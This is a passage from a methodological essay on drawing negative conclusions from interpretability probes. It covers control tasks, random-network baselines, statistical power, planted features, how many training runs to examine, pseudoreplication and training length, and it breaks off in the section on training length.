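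Some published probes were tested on conversations whose text alone reveals the attributes being probed. Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of the chatbot Llama-2-Chat, and the probes were 94% to 98% accurate. Garg trained a classifier on short word sequences from the same conversations, without access to the chatbot, and it was 92% to 98% accurate. The conversations were role-played to reveal these attributes, so they can't show that the chatbot represents its users. Finding that a probe does no better than the text classifier wouldn't show that the chatbot lacks such a representation either.

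When a text classifier scores so high that a probe can barely beat it, different test data can make room for a difference. Marks and Tegmark probed language models for whether a statement is true. On two of their datasets, which compare the sizes of numbers, Garg's text classifier reached 97% to 99%, leaving little room for a probe to score higher. Garg then took classifiers trained on those two datasets and tested them on statements about Spanish–English translations. The text classifier dropped to 49%, no better than guessing, while the published probes scored 97%.

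Errors in the ceiling matter more for negative claims than for positive ones. Researchers often don't know the ceiling and set it to 1, as Garg did for most of the published probes. This can only lower U, which is cautious for a claim that a feature is present but can make a claim of absence look better supported than it is. With a ceiling of 1, the score of 0.40 in the meta-analysis experiment would give a U of 0.34 instead of 0.82. For claims of absence, it is safer to estimate the ceiling by training strong predictors on the full input. This estimate tends to be too low, which inflates U, so a U near zero is more convincing.

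### Control tasks and shuffled labels

A floor based on simple inputs doesn't account for what the probe can achieve by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure this. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, the researcher assigns each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "cat" might always be labeled a verb. Because the labels are random, the probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and remembering its label. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on the real labels and on the random ones, then subtracts the second score from the first.

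The difference between a probe's accuracy on real labels and on random ones helps to expose false positives, but a small difference is weak evidence that the feature is absent. If a probe gets 97% on the real labels and 92% on the random ones, the difference is 5 points. With that score on the random labels, no network could have produced a difference of more than 8 points, because accuracy stops at 100%. The score on the random labels is more useful on its own. A probe that gets 92% on arbitrary labels has enough capacity and data to learn a complicated rule about words. If it then does badly on a real feature that depends on the word, the reason is unlikely to be that the probe is too weak in general.

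Subtracting the control task's score from the real task's score also makes the result less precise, because both scores are uncertain. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, derive a limit on how far a probe's score is likely to be from the best achievable one. The limit is twice as large for the difference between the two scores. Since it shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples, measuring the difference as precisely as a single score takes four times as many examples.

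A simpler control shuffles the labels among the examples, so the same word can have different labels in different places. The probe then has nothing to learn, and its score measures how well it can do through luck and overfitting. Shuffled labels give a lower baseline than control tasks do, because the probe can't improve its score by recognizing words.

### Comparing a network with random versions of itself

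In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested a large number of places without correcting for it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has similar problems, and proposes a test that compares a trained network with copies whose weights are random:

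1. Train a probe on the trained network and record its score.
2. Give the network new random weights, train a new probe on its activations and record that score. Repeat this B times.
3. Count the random networks that score at least as high as the trained one, and calculate

```
p = (1 + count) / (B + 1)
```

If 3 out of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The smallest p that 100 networks can give is 1/101. Twenty networks are enough to get p below the usual threshold of 0.05, but only if the trained network beats all of them.

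*The Dead Salmons* applied the test to three features, with 100 random networks each:

| Feature | Network and data | Layers that beat the random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | BERT, 1,000 sentences from film reviews | None |
| Part of speech | BERT, 500 sentences | Middle layers only |
| Coordinates of places | Pythia-160M, a small language model, on place names | The later layers |

For sentiment, probes on every layer of BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. Probes on random networks can also do much better than guessing, because a network with random weights still gives different words different vectors. The average vector of a sentence then depends on which words it contains, and a probe can learn from labelled examples that "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews. The result therefore doesn't mean that BERT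 fails to represent sentiment.

The sentiment test was also small. The researchers used tenfold cross-validation, which trained each probe on nine-tenths of the data, or 900 sentences. Each probe took a vector of 768 numbers as input, so it had little more than one training example per number. BERT's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, which could mean that BERT had a real signal that the test was too small to confirm.

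*The Dead Salmons* warns against concluding that the early and late layers lack information about parts of speech. Much of this information is already available from the word vectors at the input, and it remains available after passing through random layers. The test measures what training adds, so a layer that fails it may still contain plenty of information about parts of speech, just not detectably more than a random layer would.

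The test for place coordinates kept the trained word vectors and randomized only the layers above them. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly. This comparison tests whether the trained layers add anything to the word vectors. Testing whether training taught the network anything about places would require randomizing the word vectors too. A report of a negative result has to state which of these questions was tested.

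A trained network can also do better than its random copies but worse than a predictor based only on spelling. Garg showed this with the same collection of places, predicting the coordinates from short sequences of letters in the names with an R² of 0.61. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.45 because Garg's predictors included nonlinear ones.

Randomly rotating the activations, which *The Dead Salmons* lists as one way to randomize a network, is useless for an ordinary linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights in the same way gives exactly the same predictions. Every rotated copy would tie with the original, so p would always be 1.

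#### Why one random draw is not enough

The results of random controls vary, sometimes enormously. The clearest example measures a model's behaviour and doesn't involve probes. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one position in the text to another. The model had to continue a repeated pattern by predicting "B" after seeing "A B", some other text and a second "A". Xu switched off the heads that seemed responsible for this and, as a control, switched off the same number of random heads in the same layers.

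The language model Pythia 1B normally got 4.05% of these predictions right. With one random set of heads switched off, it got 36.05%, which made switching off random heads look like a ninefold improvement. Xu then drew eight more random sets, which averaged 8.02% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%. Further experiments did not explain the first result. In another model, OLMo 1B, the first draw gave 0.90% and the eight others ranged from 0.75% to 1.95%, so one draw would have been enough for that model.

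Xu recommends at least five draws if a control has a large or unexpected effect, and accepts a single draw otherwise. But the first draw may look normal by chance. If the first set of heads in Pythia 1B had given 4%, the rule would not have required more draws, even though the control varied just as much. An unusually high control is especially harmful to negative results, since it can make a real feature look absent. For probes, there is little reason not to draw several every time, because extra draws take little compute. New random labels only require training another probe, and a new random network only requires running the data through it once more.

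### Giving the probe enough data

A probe trained on too few examples can give a false negative because it doesn't learn to read the feature. A false negative can also happen when there are too few test examples to distinguish a probe that has learned the feature from one that hasn't.

#### Training examples

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, shows how convincing the results of a probe trained on too little data can look. The probes predicted where a language model's next-word predictions are worse than its confidence suggests. Carmichael scored them by their rank correlation with the model's error, after removing the effects of its confidence and the overall size of its activations, and counted scores of 0.15 or less as a missing signal.

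For one small model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Carmichael varied the number of training examples from 150 to 1,000 for each of the 896 activation dimensions. Below 450 per dimension, or about 400,000 examples in total, the score stayed between 0.145 and 0.153, around the cut-off. It rose to 0.215 at 600 examples per dimension, 0.232 at 800 and 0.248 at 1,000, so the activations had contained the signal even when the score was near the cut-off.

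The low scores alone didn't reveal that the probes had too little training data. At 150 examples per dimension, the scores of seven probes with different seeds had a standard deviation of only 0.005. A linear probe's training loss has a single lowest point, so probes trained on the same data reach nearly the same solution regardless of their seeds. Their close agreement therefore shows that the training procedure is stable, but not that there was enough data.

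The usual check is to plot a learning curve, which shows the probe's score as the amount of training data increases. If the score is still rising at the largest amount, the researcher can't yet claim that the feature is absent. Even this check could have failed on Qwen, where the score stayed flat while the data nearly tripled and only then began to rise. A flat curve is stronger evidence of absence if it covers a wide range of data, say at least tenfold, and if the same amount of data is enough for the probe to find a feature known to be present.

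The number of training examples a probe needs differs between models. Carmichael used 350 examples per dimension for most models. That would have been too few for Qwen 2.5 0.5B, but it was enough to give a clear score of 0.288 on a version of GPT-2 with 768 dimensions. Two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters scored only about 0.09. Carmichael argues that lack of data can't explain these low scores, since each probe had more than a million examples. That makes a shortage unlikely, but a learning curve for the two Llama models would be better evidence than a threshold measured on Qwen.

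The type of text used to train a probe matters as well as the amount. Carmichael trained some probes on Wikipedia articles and others on C4, a large and untidy collection of web pages. When tested on C4 text with Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe trained on C4 scored −0.029, while the probe trained on Wikipedia scored 0.191. The signal was therefore present in the model's activations for web text, but a researcher with only the C4 probe would have wrongly reported it absent. Four other models showed the same pattern, though training on C4 worked well for Phi-3 Mini. Carmichael suggests that web text makes the labels noisier.

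A low score can also mean that the signal is weak rather than absent. On Pythia 1.4B, which loses most of this signal during training, the probe scored 0.106. Ten probes trained on shuffled labels all scored lower, averaging −0.002. Carmichael's cut-off of 0.15 therefore separates useful signals from weak ones, and a score below it isn't evidence that the signal is absent.

#### Test examples

The power of a study is the probability that it reaches its intended conclusion when that conclusion is true. Zhu and colleagues estimate power for a comparison between two probes, or between the same probe on two representations. They use McNemar's test, which looks only at the test items that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong:

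```
χ² = (a − b)² / (a + b)

a = items that only the first probe gets right
b = items that only the second probe gets right
```

If a is 30 and b is 15, χ² is 225/45, or 5, which is above 3.84, the usual threshold for significance. To estimate power, Zhu and colleagues draw many random samples from the test items, calculate χ² for each sample and count how often it is significant. They repeat this for several probe seeds and aim for a power of at least 0.8.

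The same calculation can show whether a failed probe had a fair chance of beating the floor. Suppose an advantage of 5 percentage points over the floor is the smallest that would matter. Suppose also that only the probe is right on 15% of the items, and only the floor predictor is right on 10%. With 200 test items, McNemar's test would detect this advantage only about 29% of the time. A power of 0.8 takes about 780 items. For an advantage of 2 points, with the two predictors still disagreeing on a quarter of the items, it takes about 4,900. (Even with high power, a result that isn't significant doesn't by itself establish absence, which is why there are equivalence tests.)

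Zhu and colleagues also propose a way to choose the number of training examples from a small pilot study. If the pilot finds a difference d between two accuracies, their formula for a linear probe on BERT comes to roughly

```
training examples ≈ 384 / d²
```

so half the difference takes four times the data. In their experiments, datasets of the recommended size had enough power whenever there was a real difference to find. But the recommendations were unstable and often far too high. For a comparison of BERT with GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, pilots of different sizes recommended between 158,000 and 4.6 million training examples. About 16,000 turned out to be enough, along with 4,096 test items.

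The formula is also best treated as a rule of thumb rather than a guarantee, because it uses the wrong number of possible probes. Zhu and colleagues give this number as 2³² × 769, for 769 weights that can each take 2³² values, but the number of possible combinations is (2³²)⁷⁶⁹. Using the correct number would make the recommended amount of data over 350 times as large. The simulations are the more useful part of the paper.

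The pilot method does not work for negative results, because the sample size it gives grows without limit as the observed difference shrinks. When Zhu and colleagues compared a linear with a nonlinear probe on a task where the two did about equally well, one pilot gave a sample size of 7.8 million examples, and they rightly called such numbers meaningless. A researcher who expects a negative result should instead decide beforehand on the smallest difference that would matter, and use simulation to estimate the power to detect it.

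### Positive controls

A positive control is a feature known to be present in the network. If the probe misses it too, the method is at fault, and failing to find the feature of interest is very weak evidence that that feature is absent.

The control should be about as hard to find as the feature of interest. Linear probes easily detect the grammatical number of a visible noun in BERT, but this hardly shows that they could find a subtle feature that appears in one sentence out of a hundred. It helps to match the two features on the number of labelled examples, the proportion of positive ones and the number of categories. If the feature of interest has only 300 positive examples, the researcher can cut the control to 300 as well and check whether the probe still finds it.

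Other networks can serve as controls too. Carmichael made labels and trained probes in the same way for two models, and the probes scored 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.091 on Llama 3.2 3B. The success on Qwen shows that the method can work, but Llama might still store the same signal in a form that a linear probe can't read. Carmichael therefore tried nonlinear probes on Llama, and they reached only 0.102 at the same layer.

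#### Planting a feature of known strength

The most informative control is one whose strength the researcher can set. Zhu and colleagues did something close to this when they added random noise to GloVe vectors and checked when a probe became detectably worse at telling past from present tense. With a noise variance of 0.1, about 1,000 test items were enough for a power of 0.8, but with a variance of 0.03, the same power needed up to 16,384. The experiment shows how small a known change the set-up can detect, although the noise damages a feature instead of adding one.

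To plant a feature, a researcher can reverse this procedure:

1. Give each example a random label z, either +1 or −1, that has nothing to do with the text.
2. Choose a direction v in the space of activations, and add α·z·v to each activation vector h:

```
h′ = h + α·z·v
```

3. Train and test the probe on the new vectors exactly as for the real feature.
4. Repeat this with many random labels and directions, and record how often the probe detects the feature at each strength α.

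The original activations contain no information about z, so any success beyond chance must come from the planted signal. Runs with α set to 0 show how often the procedure finds a feature that isn't there.

The strength α is easiest to interpret relative to the natural variation along v. If the activations along v are normally distributed with standard deviation s, a probe that reads only this direction can be right with probability Φ(α/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At α = 0.25s, that is about 60%. The rates of detection and false alarms then determine how strongly a failure to find the feature suggests that the network doesn't represent it, by the same calculation as in the first section.

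These rates apply to the real feature only if the planted one resembles it. Real features may lie in directions where the activations vary little. In GPT-2, the direction that Carmichael's probe used was almost perpendicular to the direction of greatest variation, and the ten directions of greatest variation accounted for only 3.7% of the probe's direction. Compressing the activations to their main directions before probing would remove most of that feature but keep one planted along a main direction. It is therefore better to plant features in directions of both high and low variation.

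A planted feature added along one direction is linear, so finding it doesn't show that the probe could find nonlinear features, such as disc colour in the Othello network. To test a nonlinear probe, the researcher can plant two random signs in two directions and check whether the probe can detect if the signs match.

Planted features test the probe and its data but not the headroom, because their labels are independent of the text and so the floor is always at chance. A set-up can pass this test easily and still be unable to find the real feature, if that feature is obvious from the text or can't be inferred from it.

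## Deciding how many training runs to examine

When a probe that could have found a feature fails to find it, the failure is good evidence that one set of trained weights doesn't represent the feature. It is only weak evidence about the training recipe, because a run with a different seed might have learned the feature. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that most studies of circuits, the groups of components that carry out a computation inside a network, examine one model and often only one checkpoint. To make a claim about the recipe, a researcher has to train or download more runs and repeat the search on each.

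The simplest case is a feature that a run either learns or doesn't, so that each run is a success or a failure. (Features that runs learn to different degrees call for comparing average scores, which needs other statistics.)

### What zero successes can rule out

Suppose a recipe produces the feature in a share p of its runs. Each run then fails with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, the probability that all n of them fail is

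```
(1 − p)^n
```

If half of all runs learn the feature, three runs will all fail to learn it 12.5% of the time. If a tenth of runs learn it, ten runs will all fail to learn it 35% of the time.

To turn a series of failures into a limit on p, we look for the value of p at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

This value is the exact one-sided 95% upper bound. If p were any larger, the result would have been rarer than one in twenty.

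| Runs, all without the feature | Upper bound on the share of runs that learn it | Rule of three (3/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | – |
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |

Three failures are therefore compatible with a recipe that succeeds more often than not.

The last column uses a shortcut from medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had done an operation n times without a certain complication and wanted to know how common it might still be. To derive it, take natural logarithms of the equation above. The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so np ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n. This limit is always slightly higher than the exact one, so the shortcut is cautious. Eypasch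 and colleagues give it for n above 30. With three runs it is useless, because it gives a limit of 1, which every probability satisfies.

Solving the same equation, (1 − p)^n = 0.05, for n and rounding up gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one success. The middle column uses 0.2 instead of 0.05, for an 80% chance.

| Share of runs that learn the feature | Runs for an 80% chance of at least one success | Runs for a 95% chance |
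|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 29 |
| 0.05 | 32 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 161 | 299 |

The wording of the claim determines which row applies. "Most runs of this recipe don't learn the feature" requires five runs without a success, "fewer than one run in ten learns it" requires 29, and "fewer than one in twenty" requires 59. No number of runs can establish that the recipe never produces the feature, though a single success refutes that claim. Researchers who want to claim "fewer than one in ten" while allowing for one success have to plan for 46 runs.

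Statistical software may give a higher limit than the first table. For ten failures, a standard exact 95% interval runs from 0 to 31%, not 26%. GraphPad's *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero* explains that the program allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end of the interval, even though the true share can't be below zero, so the upper limit has 97.5% confidence. Either limit is acceptable if the researcher says which one it is.

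A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution of how plausible each value of p was before the experiment. Different priors meant to express ignorance give different results. After ten failures, a prior that treats all values of p as equally likely gives an upper limit of 24%, while another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 17%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) recommends a prior that includes what is already known. This can change the result a lot when earlier studies have measured how much runs of the same recipe vary.

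#### When the probe sometimes misses the feature

The formula assumes that the probe finds the feature in every run that has it. If the probe finds it in only a fraction s of those runs, a run gives a positive result with probability p·s. The table's value is then a bound on p·s, and dividing it by s gives the bound on p. For a probe that detects the feature 80% of the time, the upper bound on p after ten failures is 32% instead of 26%. The experiments with planted features in the previous section can be used to estimate s.

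The chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of runs. If the probe wrongly detects the feature in 5% of runs that lack it, 30 such runs will produce at least one false alarm 79% of the time. The researcher should therefore train a new probe on a single positive run and test that probe on new data before counting the run as a refutation.

### Features that only some runs learn

These calculations matter because runs of the same recipe can disagree. The clearest counts of how often they do come from small networks trained on arithmetic. These counts show how much the outcome of training can depend on the seed, but they measure only whether a network solves problems it hasn't seen. A network that answers wrongly may still represent something useful, so we can't use the counts to estimate how often a probe would fail.

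In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) studied grokking, in which a network fits its training examples and only later begins to solve new ones. Ootani fine-tuned a language model with only 11,856 parameters on sums and products of single digits, and counted a run as a success if it solved at least 70% of the unseen problems at its best point in training. In one task, the model had to find the last digit of (a + b)·(c + d) after training on 2,000 of the 10,000 possible problems. None of the three pilot runs succeeded, but when Ootani expanded the experiment to ten runs, three did.

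The two results are consistent, because if 30% of runs succeed, three runs will all fail 34% of the time. Ten runs don't measure the rate well either, since three successes in ten are compatible with true rates from 7% to 65%. But those three successes show that the model can learn the task with this recipe, although the pilot had suggested it couldn't.

Lin and Wang (2026) trained a much larger pool of runs in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*. Their small network learned to tell whether two numbers between 0 and 47 are both even or both odd, as opposed to one of each. All 1,000 runs used the same full set of training examples at every step, so only the initial weights differed. By the end of training, 177 runs solved at least 95% of the test problems. With so many runs, the estimate of the success rate is fairly precise, at about 15% to 20%.

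Most small studies of this recipe would have found few or no successful runs, and a study that found none would have been misleading. At a success rate of 17.7%, the chance that every run fails is 56% with three runs, 38% with five and 14% with ten. It takes 16 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

Yet seeds made little difference on another task in the same paper. Lin and Wang trained a network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 67, and it learned this from all 16 seeds. By the same formula as for failures, 16 successes out of 16 support a success rate of at least 83%. Both tasks are simple arithmetic on small whole numbers, and it would probably have been hard to predict which one would depend so strongly on the seed.

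Only 105 of the 1,000 runs on the odd-and-even task met all of Lin and Wang's criteria for a long delay followed by a sharp improvement, and they used the first 30 of these for their main analysis. This selection is sensible for studying how the improvement happens, but someone who saw only those 30 runs would think the recipe always works. A study that reports a negative result has to give the total number of runs, including any the researchers discarded because training went badly.

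#### One run whose intermediate steps stayed hidden

Probe scores can also differ sharply between runs, even when the runs behave alike. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) gave transformers a cycle of 16 numbered points, listed as links in shuffled order, and asked which point lies a certain number of steps after a starting point. The transformers were looped, meaning they passed their activations through the same layers repeatedly. In one version, two layers ran 16 times. After each pass, the researchers used linear probes to try to read out the points along the way. They counted a point as decodable if the probe's accuracy was at least 50 percentage points higher than that of a probe trained on shuffled labels.

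They probed three runs of this version that answered nearly all questions correctly. In two of the runs, the intermediate points on eight-step questions became decodable roughly one per pass. In the third, which answered 99% of the questions correctly, the points at steps 2 to 7 never became decodable. A researcher who had only the third run could have reported that such a network reaches the answer without representing the intermediate steps.

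Even for the third run, that conclusion would have been too strong. On four-step questions, the third run's probes beat the shuffled-label probes by 33 percentage points at step 2 and 30 at step 3, compared with 96 at both steps in one of the other runs. When Sesodia and colleagues applied the model's own output layer before the last pass, the third run spread its probability over the points at steps 2, 3 and 4 at once, instead of moving from one to the next. This run's model may represent several points at the same time, in a form that the linear probes couldn't separate well.

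Runs of one recipe can therefore differ in how they store a feature as well as in whether they have it. A researcher who searches many layers and codings on the first run, then tests only the best combination on the others, may miss a feature that another run stores differently. Repeating the whole search on every run is safer.

### The same seed on different hardware

Before counting runs, a researcher has to decide what counts as a new one. Runs with the same seed can give different results on different computers. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on how many processor threads share the work.

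Ootani trained the small language model on the last digit of a + b with 300 seeds, running each seed once with one thread and once with four. Both runs of a seed had the same starting weights and the same training data in the same order. A second comparison used 100 seeds and a different training setting, and ran each seed on a CPU and on a GPU. The last column of the table gives the number of changed outcomes we would expect if outcomes depended only on the success rates and not on the seed.

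| Comparison | Seeds | Successes | Seeds whose outcome changed | Expected if seeds had no influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One thread or four | 300 | 74 and 81 | 49 | 115 |
| CPU or GPU | 100 | 86 and 85 | 19 | 25 |

The number of threads changed which seeds succeeded but had little or no effect on how many did. Training with four threads instead of one lowered the model's best accuracy from 80% to 0% with seed 57 and raised it from 25% to 100% with seed 132. In total, 28 seeds went from failure to success and 21 went from success to failure. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates was about −7 to +2 percentage points, so a large effect on the rate is unlikely.

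So "this seed doesn't learn the feature" may be true only on one machine. A claim about a recipe should be about its success rate, which is more stable. Two runs with the same seed also don't count as two independent runs, because they clearly tend to agree: the outcome changed 49 times, compared with the 115 expected from independent runs (last column). When one run used a CPU and the other a GPU, sharing a seed mattered much less, with 19 changes compared with an expected 25.

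When runs in different environments use different seeds, a difference between the seeds can look like an effect of the environment. In Ootani's early experiments, changing the number of threads seemed to lower the success rate from 95% to 55%, and moving to a GPU seemed to lower it from 95% to 45%. Both effects disappeared when Ootani used the same seeds in both environments. Ootani recommends fixing the number of threads and the type of processor, and reporting both.

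Whether rounding matters this much in large models is unknown. The network was tiny, and all its runs started from the same pretrained weights, so the seeds varied only the fine-tuning. Sesodia and colleagues saw a similar effect when training from scratch, but their models were also small. On a second type of GPU, runs with the same seed began to diverge within a few hundred training steps, and some of the looped models could follow a different number of steps by the end.

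### When a few runs are enough

Arithmetic tasks like these are probably an extreme case, since researchers often choose them for being learned suddenly and late. The best evidence on ordinary language models, which includes probe scores, is much more reassuring. van der Wal and colleagues compared ten runs at each of five model sizes, using seven kinds of labels: parts of speech, grammatical dependencies, names of people and places, which words refer to the same thing, types of word meaning, sentiment and topic.

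For each word, their probe first combined the activations from all the layers into one vector, and then predicted the label from that vector with a linear classifier:

```
h = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_L h_L
```

Here h₁ to h_L are the word's activations at each layer, and training sets the weights α together with the classifier. The training loss adds a penalty for complicated classifiers to the usual prediction error. The sum measures how many bits it takes to describe the probe, plus the labels given the probe. Memorizing the training data does little to reduce this total, because it makes the probe's description longer.

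van der Wal and colleagues tracked three quantities over training:

- **The probe's F1 score**, averaged over the possible labels so that rare labels count as much as common ones.
- **The description length**, relative to that of a probe on the untrained network.
- **The angle between the probes from successive checkpoints**, which shows how much the position of the feature in the activations is still changing.

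All three measures followed similar paths across seeds. The paths were also very similar across model sizes, with average correlations of 0.99 for the F1 score, 0.98 for the description length and 0.94 for the angle. For these features, a second or third run would have added little to what the first one showed.

The same runs agreed much less in their behaviour. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds on individual multiple-choice questions, and it settled at about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Stable probe scores therefore don't mean the models are interchangeable.

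#### Two outliers in fifty runs

The two outlying runs, both with 410 million parameters, had final accuracies more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, and only these two had sudden spikes in their training loss. Van der Wal and colleagues identified them by accuracy, loss and statistics of the weights, not by probe scores, so we can't use them to estimate how often a probe would fail by bad luck. But a researcher who picked one of the ten models of this size at random would have had a one-in-five chance of studying an outlier.

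When only one run is available, checking the training loss is an easy precaution. If the loss has a spike, a failed probe on that run is less reliable evidence. Identifying bad runs early enough to abandon them would be harder. The weights of the two outliers began to look unusual long before their accuracy dropped, but predicting final accuracy from the weights required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

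#### Which features and layers are stable

Other studies suggest that stability depends on the feature. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) studied the smallest Pythia models and found that attention heads that look back exactly one position appeared at roughly the same point of training with every seed. These heads are simple and help with almost any text. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of models with different seeds, which is another measure of behaviour. The models came to agree faster and more reliably on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of" than on rare words and content words. The predictions of different seeds moved apart early on, then came closer together again in larger models but not in smaller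 ones.

The number of runs needed may also depend on the layer. In *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023) tried to translate the representations of 25 BERTs with different seeds into one another, and found that the early layers were generally more alike than the later ones. They advise checking whether representations agree across seeds before probing them, and probing several models if the representations disagree. The probes of van der Wal and colleagues combined all layers, so their scores could be stable even if a single late layer varied from run to run.

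Negative results usually concern features that are rarer or harder than parts of speech, which apply to every word. The stability of the seven common features is therefore weak evidence that a feature that matters in one sentence out of a thousand would also be stable.

#### How earlier evidence changes the number of runs

A Bayesian calculation shows how much such evidence is worth. Suppose earlier studies of the same recipe suggest the following about features of this kind:

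- There is a 45% chance that no run learns the feature.
- There is a 45% chance that 95% of runs learn it.
- There is a 10% chance that the share lies anywhere between 0 and 100%, with all values equally likely.

If we start by assuming that seeds tend to agree, then after three failures the probability that more than a fifth of runs learn the feature is 2%. If we instead start by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, it is 41%. Three runs can therefore be plenty if seeds are known to agree, but far too few if nobody knows whether they do. The difference comes entirely from the starting assumptions, so these need support from multi-run studies of a similar model and a similar feature.

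A few runs are also enough when the claim is modest. A claim about a single checkpoint needs only one run. A researcher who expects the feature to appear can train one network at a time and stop at the first one that represents it. If the true rate is 30% of runs and the researcher plans for at most nine, this takes about three runs on average.

Researchers often don't need to train new models. The fifty runs of van der Wal and colleagues are public, as are the 25 BERTs that Ren and colleagues used. For models with 160 million parameters, van der Wal and colleagues also released a few runs in which only the data order or only the initial weights differ, so a researcher can test which of the two causes runs to disagree. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) uses a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers that differ only in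 their seeds. If a probe that always detects the feature when it is present found it in none of the 1,000, the upper bound on the share of runs with the feature would be 0.3%.

### Why probe seeds don't count as training runs

Counting probe seeds as training runs makes the upper bound too low. If twenty probes with different seeds all fail on one network, a researcher who counts them as twenty runs gets a bound of 14%. The correct bound for the recipe is 95%, because the researcher has examined only one training run.

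Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) illustrates it with a simulated computer network that sends a million data packets in one run. The packets all share one layout and one seed, so they aren't independent, and formulas that assume independence give confidence intervals that are far too narrow. The guide recommends summarizing each independent run by a single number and calculating the statistics from those numbers.

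For probes, we can calculate how much the mistake matters. Suppose average scores differ between training runs with a standard deviation of σ_run, and between probe seeds on the same run with a standard deviation of σ_probe. With R runs and k probes on each, the standard error of the overall average is

```
√( σ_run² / R  +  σ_probe² / (R·k) )
```

More probes shrink only the second term. Take σ_run = 0.05 and σ_probe = 0.01:

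| Design | Standard error if every probe counts as a run | Correct standard error for the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run, 20 probes | 0.002 | 0.050 |
| 5 runs, 1 probe each | 0.023 | 0.023 |

In the first design, the reported error is more than twenty times too small for a claim about the recipe.

Training a probe with several seeds shows how much its score depends on the probe's own training. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, tested whether language models represent who is meant to leave in sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave". They trained their probes with three seeds on one released checkpoint of each model, and the best scores varied with a standard deviation of at most 0.064. They correctly describe this as variation in the training of the probe. Because they used only one checkpoint of each model, their results don't show whether another training run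 of the same model would give the same score.

Fine-tuning creates the same problem one level up. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned each of their 25 BERTs with five seeds, which gives 125 models. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* keeps only one fine-tuning seed for each BERT, so that the 25 results are independent. The other hundred aren't worthless, but they are worth less than new runs. If ρ is the correlation between two models that come from the same pretraining run, the 125 models are worth about

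```
125 / (1 + 4ρ)
```

independent ones for estimating an average. That is 125 if ρ is 0, 42 if it is 0.5 and 25 if it is 1.

Layers, checkpoints and test sentences from one run share its seed, so none of them counts as a new run. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) applies the same rule to interventions, treating the training seed as the independent unit however many changes the researchers make to one network.

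Whether runs count as independent also depends on the claim. Ootani's 300 seeds are 300 independent runs for a claim about fine-tuning that pretrained model, but only one run for a claim about how the model was pretrained, because they all start from the same weights. Likewise, Lin and Wang's 1,000 runs share one set of training examples, so the 17.7% success rate applies to that set, and a different sample of the same size might give another rate.

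When probe training is unreliable, as it can be for nonlinear probes, it is still worth training probes from a few seeds on every run. The researcher can pick the best probe for each run on validation data and score it once on test data, so each run still contributes one result. This raises the chance of detecting the feature in a run that has it, which tightens the upper bound on p, the share of runs that have the feature. If the detection rate is 50%, ten runs with no detection give an upper bound of 52%. Raising the rate to 90% lowers the bound to 29% without training another network.

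## Training the model for long enough

The upper bound on the share of runs that learn a feature applies only to the training length the researcher tested. If ten runs all stop at step 100,000 without the feature, probably few runs of this recipe learn it by then, but the same ten networks might all have it at step 200,000 if training continued.

Training length matters most for things that networks learn suddenly and late, as in grokking. Most grokking studies measure behaviour, not probe scores, and a probe might detect the relevant features before the network can solve new problems.

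### Learning times across seeds and settings

Ootani trained the small language model from the previous section to give the last digit of a + b, in a setting where all ten seeds eventually succeeded. Accuracy on unseen problems stayed near chance, then rose sharply after about 320 passes through the training data with the fastest seed and 760 with the slowest. A researcher who stopped every run after 300 passes would have seen ten failures out of ten and calculated an upper bound of 26% on the success rate, which was close to 100% with longer training.

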